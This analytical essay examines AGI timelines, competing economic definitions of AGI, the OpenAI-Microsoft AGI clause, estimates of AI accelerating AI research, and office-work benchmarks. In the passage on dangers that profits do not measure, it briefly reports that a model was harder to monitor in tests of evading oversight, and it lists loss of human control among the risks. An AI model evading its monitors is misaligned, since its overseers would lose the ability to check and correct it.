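In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) accepts for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI, and asks how different AGI would have to be from them. He treats the history of AI as an evolutionary tree, in which today's chatbots share a recent ancestor with each other and a much older one with other kinds of neural network. The size of the missing idea depends on how far back AGI would branch off.

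The main branching points on Alexander's list are the multilayer perceptron, an early type of neural network (1967), modern deep learning (2010), and the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models (2017). Smaller, more recent steps include training on human ratings (2022) and having models reason at length before they answer (2024). LeCun thinks AGI may well come from deep learning, but not from language models, so his branch would start between 2010 and 2017. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, so his would start earlier.

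To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Suppose that a years have passed since the last advance of a given size, and that we have no reason to think we are early or late in the gap before the next one. Then the chance that the next one comes within t years is:

$$P(\text{next advance within } t) = \frac{t}{a+t}$$

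The chance is one half when t equals a, and one quarter when t is a third of a. An advance as big as the transformer therefore has a 50 percent chance of arriving within nine years and a 25 percent chance within three. The second and third rows of this table match Alexander's figures, and the others use the same formula.

| Size of the missing idea | Years since the last one (in 2026) | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within 7 years |
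|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before answering (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 78% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 44% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 30% |
| Multilayer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 11% |

Even if AGI needs something as new as the multilayer perceptron was, the chance of getting it within seven years is about 100 times the figure in the Effective Altruism Forum essay.

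The formula is crude, though, and its most serious weakness is that it estimates the chance of any new paradigm rather than the right one. An advance as important as the transformer could arrive in 2029 and improve video generation without making machines learn any more like people. If only one in three such advances would supply what AI still needs to become AGI, the chance of getting the right one is much lower than the table shows. The list of landmarks was also chosen in hindsight, and a different list would give different waits. A skeptic could count from the 1950s, when researchers first tried to make machines learn, and say that the problem has gone unsolved for 70 years.

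Alexander would answer that most of the research has happened recently. The number of AI researchers has grown enormously, which should offset the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. One can apply Lindy's law to research effort instead of years. If the total amount of AI research doubles every five years, for example, then a problem that is still unsolved today has even odds of being solved within the next five years.

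A new paradigm would still take time to develop. The transformer appeared five years before ChatGPT, but Alexander thinks companies spent most of that time building up computing power, which they now have. An AI company that believed in a new method in 2030 could train a very large model with it almost immediately. This timeline seems too optimistic, because existing chips and software suit existing methods, and a different kind of learning might need different ones. But the computing power already in place is a good reason to expect development to take less than the nine years between the transformer and today's models.

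The third step, that nobody is close, is hard to check because companies keep their best ideas secret. LeCun's AMI Labs, Sutton's Oak Lab and Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence are all trying to find something better than current methods. Alexander adds that the largest companies have little reason to risk a new approach while scaling still works, but that if it stopped working, they would spend a few months trying proposals they already had. The delay would be short only if one of those proposals worked.

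### Whether AI can speed up the search

Patel compares the plan to have automated researchers find whatever is missing to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. He says that people have struggled with the problem for most of a century, and now a machine without a child's basic ability to learn is supposed to solve it.

But someone can invent a thing without having the ability it provides. The engineers who built the first chess computer to beat a world champion could not have beaten him themselves. In 2026, systems with fixed weights also solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Patel's objection is stronger if research on learning depends on years of accumulated judgment about what works, because a system without continual learning would lack that judgment. A learning algorithm is also harder to check than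 a proof, because researchers may have to train a large model to find out whether an idea that helped a small one still helps.

His objection also concerns full automation, but automation well short of that would cast doubt on the claim that AGI is far off. The researchers at AI companies already have a child's ability to learn. If AI writes their code, runs their experiments and analyzes the results, they can test more ideas, even if every important idea is still theirs.

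Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates how much of this work AI already does. By the company's count, Claude led about 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level request while people supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it entirely without people.

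IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale from 0 to 5. These are Anthropic's own models, and they may misjudge how much people contributed. The 26 percent figure also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If it were the share of everyone's working time, and Claude's part took no time, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. Claude's help with the remaining work could increase that speed further.

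METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews to estimate how fast the company was improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that performance on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not surprise them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

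Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

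If the estimate is right, researchers themselves must be working much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. AI research speeds up only the algorithms, so they have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double progress overall. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple model of the relationship is:

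$$\text{rate of algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labor} \times \text{computing power for experiments}}$$

With the same computing power, labor then has to grow by a factor of 4 to 9, the square of 2 to 3. Cotra raises this to roughly 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times from their internal models.

How much a gain in labor productivity speeds up overall progress is disputed. In the spring, Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it then saw. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took that to mean a gain of about 40-fold and argued that a 5-fold gain would be enough. By Anthropic's spring estimate, a 12-fold gain would be far too small to double progress, so either that estimate was wrong or one of the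 autumn estimates is too high.

If AI speeds up the search for the missing idea as much as Cotra thinks it speeds up algorithms in general, ten years of searching would take three to five. But the search for a new way of learning may not resemble the work METR measured. Much of a company's progress comes from small improvements that researchers can test within days or weeks. A new paradigm may look worse than the old one for years, as neural networks did for much of their history, and someone has to decide that it deserves more time. Models are weaker at that kind of judgment. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models scored 65 percent on average on real tasks from Epoch AI, including planning research projects.

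A skeptic can accept METR's result and still hold the no-path claim, since Anthropic might be improving language models twice as fast without getting any closer to a system that learns like a person. It is much harder to be confident that AI will make no difference to the search for the missing breakthrough. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, finds existing evidence insufficient for forecasting automated AI research and warns that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

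### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, has changed its forecasts several times. It uses a demanding definition of AGI as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Patel's billions of minds that pool their learning would surely meet this definition, while a system that only matched an average office worker would not. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the dates by which two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, thought there was a 50% chance of AGI.

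| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 (Kokotajlo), 2021 (Lifland) | 2050 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Newspapers reported in January 2026 that the group had pushed its forecast back, and some gave 2034 as the new date. Those reports are now out of date, and they were misleading when they were published. Several compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a midpoint from a new model, and treated the model's default settings, which were Lifland's, as Kokotajlo's view.

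By April, Kokotajlo had moved his midpoint forecast for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, the group moved its dates slightly earlier again.

The large change came on November 10, five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their individual estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 percent. In January, Lifland had given AGI an even chance of arriving by 2035.

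They extrapolated several trends to reach the 2027 date:

- The recent rate of improvement in research taste, which is skill at choosing promising experiments, gives July or September 2027.
- The levels of automation that Anthropic reported give late 2027.
- The speedups that Anthropic's staff report give mid-2028.
- The group's own model, restricted to cases in which AI now speeds up progress 1.7 times, gives February 2027. It gives a later date if AI had sped up progress only 1.2 times in May.

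These findings are not independent, because they all rely heavily on data from Anthropic. The authors name METR's report as their biggest single reason for changing their minds. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Such a surprising observation means that either the model or the observation was badly wrong, and the authors had not settled on why the model failed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported less dramatic evidence in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent.

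A forecast that moves by years after one partly redacted report deserves less trust than its precise dates suggest. But the skeptics made their forecasts before nearly all the evidence about AI's role in AI research appeared, and the odds in the Effective Altruism Forum essay now look indefensible. Patel's forecast of ten to twenty years could still be right, particularly for AGI as he defines it.

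The extrapolations also assume that research taste and automation will keep improving, without a new breakthrough, until AI outdoes the best human researchers. If language models lack something that research requires and more training cannot supply, those trends should level off before then. Someone who still thinks AGI is far off for that reason should therefore expect the "superhuman AI researcher" not to appear in 2027, even if companies do nothing to slow down.

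## Defining AGI by economic output

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will outperform top human experts. People who run companies more often describe the goal by the work AI will do or the money it will make. Several economic definitions exist, and a system could easily meet one and fail the others.

### Five definitions

OpenAI's charter, first published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous" and able to "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition does not specify how to measure a share of work, or whether the humans are average workers or the best in their field. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also gives a definition that does not mention work, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeats the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define the term.

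A second definition is based on profit. In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported the terms of an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, its main financial backer. According to the report, quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI would have achieved AGI under the agreement "only when" it had systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, a cumulative sum of about $100 billion.

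In February 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Patel in the interview *Satya Nadella* that a company claiming some AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that the real benchmark was "the world growing at 10%". The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year, so 10 percent growth would add about $10 trillion in the first year. An economy growing that fast doubles in just over seven years, compared with 35 years at 2 percent. The 10 percent figure is loose, since Nadella also mentioned 5 percent after inflation for rich countries. He proposed growth as a better goal than AGI, though others have since treated it as a definition of AGI.

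The economic Turing test adapts Alan Turing's 1950 test, which judges a machine by whether people can tell it from a person in conversation. An employer hires a remote worker for a trial period without knowing whether the worker is a person or an AI. If the employer wants to keep the worker and it turns out to be an AI, the AI has passed the test for that job.

Patel has defined AGI as billions of minds that pool what they learn, but *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* gives a much weaker standard, the ability to "completely automate 95% of knowledge work jobs". In a podcast quoted in CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AGI definition*, he said the "ultimate definition" is AI that can do about 98 percent of all jobs at least as well, as fast and as cheaply as a person. He finds the version limited to office work more useful for near-term debates because robotics is progressing more slowly.

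METR puts the $100 billion and 10 percent growth definitions in a separate group, based on economic effect. The other three define AGI by what a system can do at work. Economic effects depend on prices, laws and how quickly companies reorganize, as well as on what a system can do, so they can arrive long after the ability that causes them, or never.

### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

In 2019 OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing power. It said that the obvious way to raise it was to build a product, but that this would change the company's focus. It decided instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's commercial rights would not cover AGI itself. The contract became public as an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and it uses the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter almost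 word for word, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*.

This let OpenAI take a large company's money and still maintain that AGI would serve its mission, but it was a serious risk for Microsoft. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) quotes OpenAI's account of its structure, which says "the board determines when we've attained AGI". So OpenAI's board would make a declaration that OpenAI would gain from, using a definition that nobody knew how to measure.

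The profit threshold makes sense as protection against that risk. The $100 billion came from the limit on what early investors could earn, not from how much a general intelligence would be worth. If OpenAI could not declare AGI until its systems could earn enough to pay those investors in full, it could not use an early declaration to avoid paying them. The threshold was also far off. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* points out that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

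On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement under which it would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration.

| Agreement | How to settle whether AGI exists | What AGI would change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The charter's definition | Microsoft has no rights to AGI |
| 2023, as reported | The charter's definition, plus the ability to earn about $100 billion | Microsoft has no rights to AGI |
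| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and the panel verifies it | OpenAI stops sharing revenue, and Microsoft loses its exclusivity and its rights to confidential research methods |
| April 2026 | Nobody has to | Nothing |

Microsoft apparently won substantial concessions in the 2025 terms, according to Nolan (2025) in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*. It kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, now including models built after AGI, and its rights to research methods would have lapsed in 2030 anyway. But the panel had the same problem as the board before it. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticized the companies for publishing no definition, criteria or names of panel members. Both chief executives had dismissed the idea of AGI earlier that year, but their contract still depended on it.

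A joint statement in February 2026 left these terms unchanged, but the companies dropped them two months later. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, it shares revenue with Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison took the phrase about progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Brockman confirmed this in September when he said that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract.

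The companies said they wanted flexibility and certainty. With billions of dollars at stake, they had tried a definition, a profit threshold and a panel of experts before agreeing to terms that don't depend on whether AGI has been reached. This is good evidence that the charter's definition is too vague to settle a dispute, though people can use a term sensibly without being able to write it into a contract. The change also meant that declaring AGI no longer had contractual consequences. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal claim of AGI would have gone to the panel, and OpenAI's payments would have stopped if the panel agreed. No such review was required when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

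### Advertising, free software and tractors

Profit alone is not enough for AGI. A system that only chooses which advertisement to show each person could well earn $100 billion, since Google's advertising business has earned several times that over the years, but nobody would call it general. The reported contract does not treat profit as enough. "Only when" makes the profits a requirement for AGI, and OpenAI would also have had to pass the charter's test of work. People who joked that Microsoft had defined AGI as $100 billion mostly missed this.

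If a charity builds an AGI and gives it away, it earns nothing. The definition still covers this case because it uses the word "ability", and the charity could have charged for the AGI, but someone then has to estimate how much. That depends on the competition. If five companies sell equally good AGIs, they will undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of running the computers, and their profits may be small even though their customers gain enormously.

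Growth is a good measure of whether AI has made people richer, which is what Nadella cares about, but it has similar weaknesses as a way to detect AGI. A very cheap source of energy might speed up growth without any AI, and an AGI might exist for years before growth changed. In a second interview with Patel, Nadella said that the Industrial Revolution had been spreading for 70 years before it showed up in growth, and that companies have to change how they work before a new technology raises growth. He thought AI might do in 20 or 25 years what had once taken 70 or even 150. If he is right, AGI could exist for two decades before growth met his benchmark.

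The charter's definition is hard to apply because the work that people are paid to do changes when machines take over part of it. More than half of English workers once worked on the land. Machines now do most of what they did, and do it far better, so by the standards of that time they outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But food became cheap, and people moved into factories and later into offices. Only about 1 percent of workers in England farm today, and nobody thinks that tractors and harvesters do half of the country's work. The charter would exclude tractors because they are not "highly autonomous", but self-driving tractors would raise the same problem.

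### Three ways to count "most work"

For example, suppose an economy has 100 kinds of task, for which buyers pay workers a total of $1,000 a day. An AI learns to do 60 of them, which pay $5 each, or $300 in total. The other 40 pay $17.50 each, or $700 in total.

The AI then does its 60 tasks for a third of the old price. Buyers want no more of these tasks than before, so they spend $100 on the AI and the $200 they save on more of the work that only people can do.

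| Measure | AI | People | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Wages before the AI arrived | $300 | $700 | 30% |
| Spending after prices fell | $100 | $900 | 10% |

The AI has the same abilities in every row, but it does most of the work by the first measure, less than a third by the second and a tenth by the third.

The last row also depends on what buyers want. If total spending stays the same, the AI's share of it is:

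$$\text{share after} = s \times k \times q$$

Here s is the share of wages that the AI's tasks earned before, k is the new price as a fraction of the old one, and q is how many times as much of this work people now buy. In the example, the AI's share is 0.3 × 1/3 × 1, or 10 percent. If the lower price led people to buy six times as much, its share would be 60 percent. Nadella expects demand to grow a great deal. He recalled that Microsoft sold little server software in India, but its cloud business there became far bigger once customers could pay for small amounts.

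Wages before the change are probably the best of the three measures for judging a new system. The number of tasks depends on how finely someone divides the work, since "answer the mail" can be one task or twenty. Spending after prices fall can make an important technology look trivial. If AI did all office work for almost nothing, and people earned their living with their hands, AI's share of spending might be tiny, but most people would still say that AGI had arrived.

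But the definition has to state which year's wages it uses. If the year is too early, farm machines qualify as AGI. If the year keeps moving forward, the work being counted shifts toward what AI cannot do, and AI may never reach "most" however much it improves. The sensible choice is a year shortly before the system appeared. Patel's 95 percent needs the same details, because 95 percent of office jobs by number is a different target from 95 percent by pay.

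### The argument that a business does not need AGI

People who hold the economic view can do without a definition of AGI altogether. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Buyers pay for completed work.
2. Completing the work does not require general intelligence.
3. A business is worth building if buyers will pay more for the work than it costs to do.
4. Therefore, an AI company does not need AGI to justify its business.

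The first premise is nearly always true. A company that wants its invoices processed does not care whether the system that processes them could also learn unrelated skills. Exceptions, such as patients who want a human therapist, make up a limited part of the economy. The second premise is plainly true of some work, since calculators and spreadsheets have earned their makers a lot of money, but people dispute how much work it covers.

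Nadella states this view more clearly than any other leader of a large company. He told Patel that he watches the revenue Microsoft gets from running models for customers, because a company can "go off the rails" by building for demand that does not exist. In the second interview he described AI as a tool and borrowed the computer scientist Raj Reddy's phrase "cognitive amplifier". When he called AGI milestones nonsensical, Microsoft could have lost valuable rights if OpenAI declared AGI. He therefore had an interest in the matter, but his argument does not depend on his motives.

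At OpenAI, this view coexists with the company's mission. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, Friar (2026) makes the company's case by pointing to projects that people can now take on but previously lacked the hours, money or specialist help to do. In July 2024, OpenAI showed its staff a five-level scale of progress that ended with AI able to do the work of a whole organization. Goldman noted that the scale did not include AGI. More recently, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder, they said they would define what that meant rather than try to "satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI".

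Other executives have wanted AGI itself. According to Fortune (2025), Elon Musk founded xAI to build it, and Mark Zuckerberg said Meta was committed to "building full general intelligence" for its next products. Zuckerberg's goal was therefore still partly economic.

### Why a job is more than a list of tasks

The second premise becomes doubtful when the work is a whole job. Suppose an AI can do 19 of a payroll clerk's 20 tasks, and the last is to notice when something looks wrong and know whom to call. The AI may let a clerk handle several times as many payrolls, which is worth a lot, but the employer still needs a clerk who understands the other 19 tasks well enough to notice problems.

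Patel mentions the "O-ring dynamics" of office work, an economist's term for this kind of dependence. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure was enough to destroy the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, however well the other parts worked. In work like this, the value of all the other tasks can depend on the last few. If Patel is also right that nobody can train a model for all of those tasks in advance, an AI that could do nearly every job would need something close to general intelligence.

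The objection is convincing against the claim that AI without general intelligence will replace most workers, but much weaker against the claim that such AI can be a useful product. An accounting firm will pay for software that prepares tax returns even if an accountant has to check them, and the software company can make a good profit. This second claim supports a smaller business, however. A company that spends as if it will capture most of the world's office wages needs the first claim to be true.

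The economic Turing test deals with this problem best of the five definitions, because a trial period includes the tasks that nobody thought to write down. The trial has to be long enough, though, because an employer might not find out in a month that a worker doesn't improve with experience. An employer might also keep a mediocre AI because it costs a hundredth as much as a person, or realize that the worker is an AI because it returns a 40-page report in four seconds. And since the test covers one job at a time, anyone using it to define AGI still has to decide how many jobs an AI must pass and how to weight them.

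### Dangers that profits do not measure

A system's earnings are a very poor measure of the harm it could do. METR's survey of definitions lists several severe risks from AGI, including help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, manipulation of public opinion and loss of human control. According to the survey, systems short of AGI could also pose these risks to a lesser degree. A model's help in designing a pathogen, for example, would add nothing to its maker's profits or to economic growth.

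Axios reported that GPT-6 Astra, for example, was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called this a serious decline. Both facts would matter just as much if Astra had no paying customers. A company could even keep its most dangerous model for its own research and never sell access to it.

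The problem is practical for OpenAI because its charter includes a safety promise that depends on how close a rival is to AGI. If another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to AGI first, OpenAI has promised to stop competing with it and start helping. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. The promise was meant to prevent a race that left no time for safety precautions. But if AGI means outperforming humans at most paid work, a rival could have a system able to cause a catastrophe while still far from triggering the promise.

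A defender of economic definitions can reply that safety needs its own tests. OpenAI has such tests, and it delayed Astra's release for more safety work after finding that the model might reach the critical level. This is a good answer for release decisions, but it doesn't solve the problem with the promise in the charter, which still depends on how close someone is to AGI.

### When moving the goalposts is fair

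People who expect AGI soon often accuse skeptics of moving the goalposts by demanding something new each time AI does what they said it could not. Patel concedes that the accusation is often fair. But he says that if he had been shown Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. Gemini 3 was a leading model when he was writing, and it could not do this, so he concluded that his old idea of AGI had been too narrow.

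He made the same point in terms of money in a podcast quoted in CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AI benchmarks*. An AGI should at least be able to do white-collar work, for which employers pay tens of trillions of dollars a year. If models keep passing benchmarks without producing value on that scale, it makes sense to ask what gap people overlooked.

Whether this is fair depends on whether the goal has changed or only the way of measuring progress toward it. Suppose the goal has always been to automate 95 percent of office jobs, and a benchmark was only a way of estimating how close AI had come. Then replacing a benchmark that gave poor estimates is ordinary good practice, just as a driving school would replace a written test that turned out not to predict accidents. When Brockman posted in September that ARC-AGI-3 was saturated, the AI researcher Toby Walsh told ACS, the Australian Computer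 Society, that this test covers only one part of AGI and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it. That doesn't move the goalposts, since ARC-AGI-3 never tested whether an AI could hold down a job.

Changing the goal itself is different, and Patel already expects to find something else missing in 2030. If skeptics can add requirements after every success, nothing can prove them wrong. Patel avoids this problem as long as he keeps the 95 percent figure.

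Patel's use of revenue as evidence is weaker. In the example of the 100 tasks, the AI took over work that had earned $300 and was paid only $100 for it. The cheaper AI gets, the more its revenue will understate what it can do. Slow adoption could have the same effect, but Patel calls that explanation "cope". He argues that skilled immigrants fit into the economy immediately and that an AGI would be even easier to take on. It could read a company's files and messages in minutes, and an employer who had vetted one copy would know what the next would be like. This is a good reason to think that a true substitute for an office worker would spread quickly, at least where the law allowed it, but it doesn't suggest that the substitute would earn as much as the worker did.

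A skeptic can avoid both problems by naming the jobs, the year and the share in advance, and valuing the work AI has taken over at the wages people used to earn for it. Low revenue would then not count against AI that had become cheap, and the skeptic would have to concede once AI reached the stated share.

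## How much paid work AI can do

Researchers can test whether an AI meets the economic view's standard by comparing its work with that of people paid to do the same job. Two benchmarks do this. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 85 percent of comparisons on GDPval, but on only 6 percent of projects in the Remote Labor Index.

### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 office occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5 percent of US output. In each sector they chose the occupations with the highest total wages, leaving out those in which less than 60 percent of the tasks are digital.

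Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote from a price list while following World Health Organization standards. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. Other experts in the same occupation read the request and rank two or more unlabeled responses, including one by a person. A model's score is the percentage of comparisons in which its response ties or beats the person's, on a subset of 220 tasks.

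In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with 47.6 percent. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent by February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5. These scores are less exact than they look, because human graders agree with each other only 71 percent of the time.

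OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch results for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Astra on an adapted version and rated it about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A 400-point Elo lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, so Astra would lose about 56 percent of its comparisons with Sol. Astra took 24 steps per task, compared with Sol's 45, and may have stopped too early. A model can evidently get much better at mathematics without getting better at office work.

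GDPval covers only part of each job. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or talking to other people. Each request also contains all the necessary context, whereas workers often have to find out what their boss wants. The models did worse when the researchers removed some of that context.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 whole projects that people had already completed, collected mostly from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished product. One project was a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and another was a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less.

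Three evaluators compare the AI's product with the freelancer's. The AI succeeds if its product satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and "would be accepted by a reasonable client". The automation rate is the percentage of successes.

In the first round of Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. Nearly half of the failed projects were of poor quality, and more than a third were incomplete. Some contained files that would not open, or showed a house whose design changed from one view to the next. The agents did better at sound effects, logos and written reports.

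| When | GDPval, wins or ties | Remote Labor Index, automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first results | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Mid-2026, GPT-5.5 on both | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| November 2026 | no official score | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose slowly at first and then very fast. Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent in July. Scale Labs lists Opus 5.5 at 21.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8 percent, a difference of about one project. In November, Fable 5.2 nearly doubled the previous best score.

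Better test conditions account for some of this improvement. In the earliest tests an agent had one hour and little relevant software. By July it had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized its work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. But Opus 4.5 already had more time and software than the first agents and scored only about 4 percent, so most of the later improvement probably came from better models.

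Progress on written work has been steadier. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based job tasks. They found that models had improved broadly and continuously, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow kinds of work.

### Why GPT-5.5 did well on one test and badly on the other

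The two benchmarks use different standards, but this probably explains only a small part of the gap. GDPval graders say which product they prefer, while Remote Labor Index evaluators decide whether a client would accept the AI's product, which must also be about as good as the freelancer's. That requirement makes the index's standard not very different from a win or tie on GDPval. Acceptance alone would be an easier standard, because an expert could prefer a colleague's report and still accept the AI's.

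How closely the graders look may matter more. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but anyone who opened the actual 3D model could see that it was crude and had no surface textures. The Center for AI Safety also used an AI judge, which gave GPT-5.5 17.9 percent, almost three times the human evaluators' figure. Even that score was far below 85 percent, so most of the gap must come from the work itself.

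GDPval tasks mostly require research and writing, and the results are usually documents, spreadsheets or slides. Remote Labor Index projects lean heavily toward design, video, audio and 3D modeling, which are harder for language models. Evaluators must be able to see or hear the result, so Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end programming, one of the things language models do best. They also left out customer service and other work that involves talking to clients.

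Project length seems to matter much less. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that took people longer. The models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long coding jobs in minutes.

Scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index don't measure the percentage of all paid work that AI can do. GDPval leaves out much of what makes an office job difficult, and the Remote Labor Index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Neither tests whether an AI gets better at a job over several months. Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI achieved near-perfect scores, people would delegate more tasks to it, as programmers now do, and spend more time planning and checking.

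*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* gives another reason why such scores may overstate AI's economic value. Patel argues that the best office workers produce a disproportionate share of the value, so a model that matches the typical worker is worth less than its score suggests. But the same reasoning implies that AI's effect could grow abruptly once it matches the best workers.

### Finding the right files

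Both benchmarks give the model the files it needs and little else. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) introduced a test closer to ordinary office work. Its 91 tasks belong to four simulated projects, each lasting several weeks, with nearly 2,000 source files in all. The model has to produce outputs such as financial models and board presentations by searching through emails, Slack messages and meeting transcripts, some of which contradict each other.

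At launch in June 2026, the best model, Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3 percent of tasks. Many professionals might also fail this strict standard. But on about a third of the tasks, no model passed more than half of the checks. The stronger models passed about 55 percent of checks that needed only the instructions and about 40 percent of those that needed five or more files.

Newer models have since overtaken Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* ranks Claude Sonnet 5.5 first, ahead of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, but its Elo ratings only compare models with each other. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* measures pass rates on 122 long professional tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with an average score of 77.4 percent, but it fully passes only 45.9 percent of the tasks.

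### How much time a partly reliable model saves

A model can be useful long before it is reliable enough to work alone. Suppose that a worker lets a model try a task, checks the result and does the task from scratch if the result is not good enough. The expected time is:

$$T = R + (1-w)H$$

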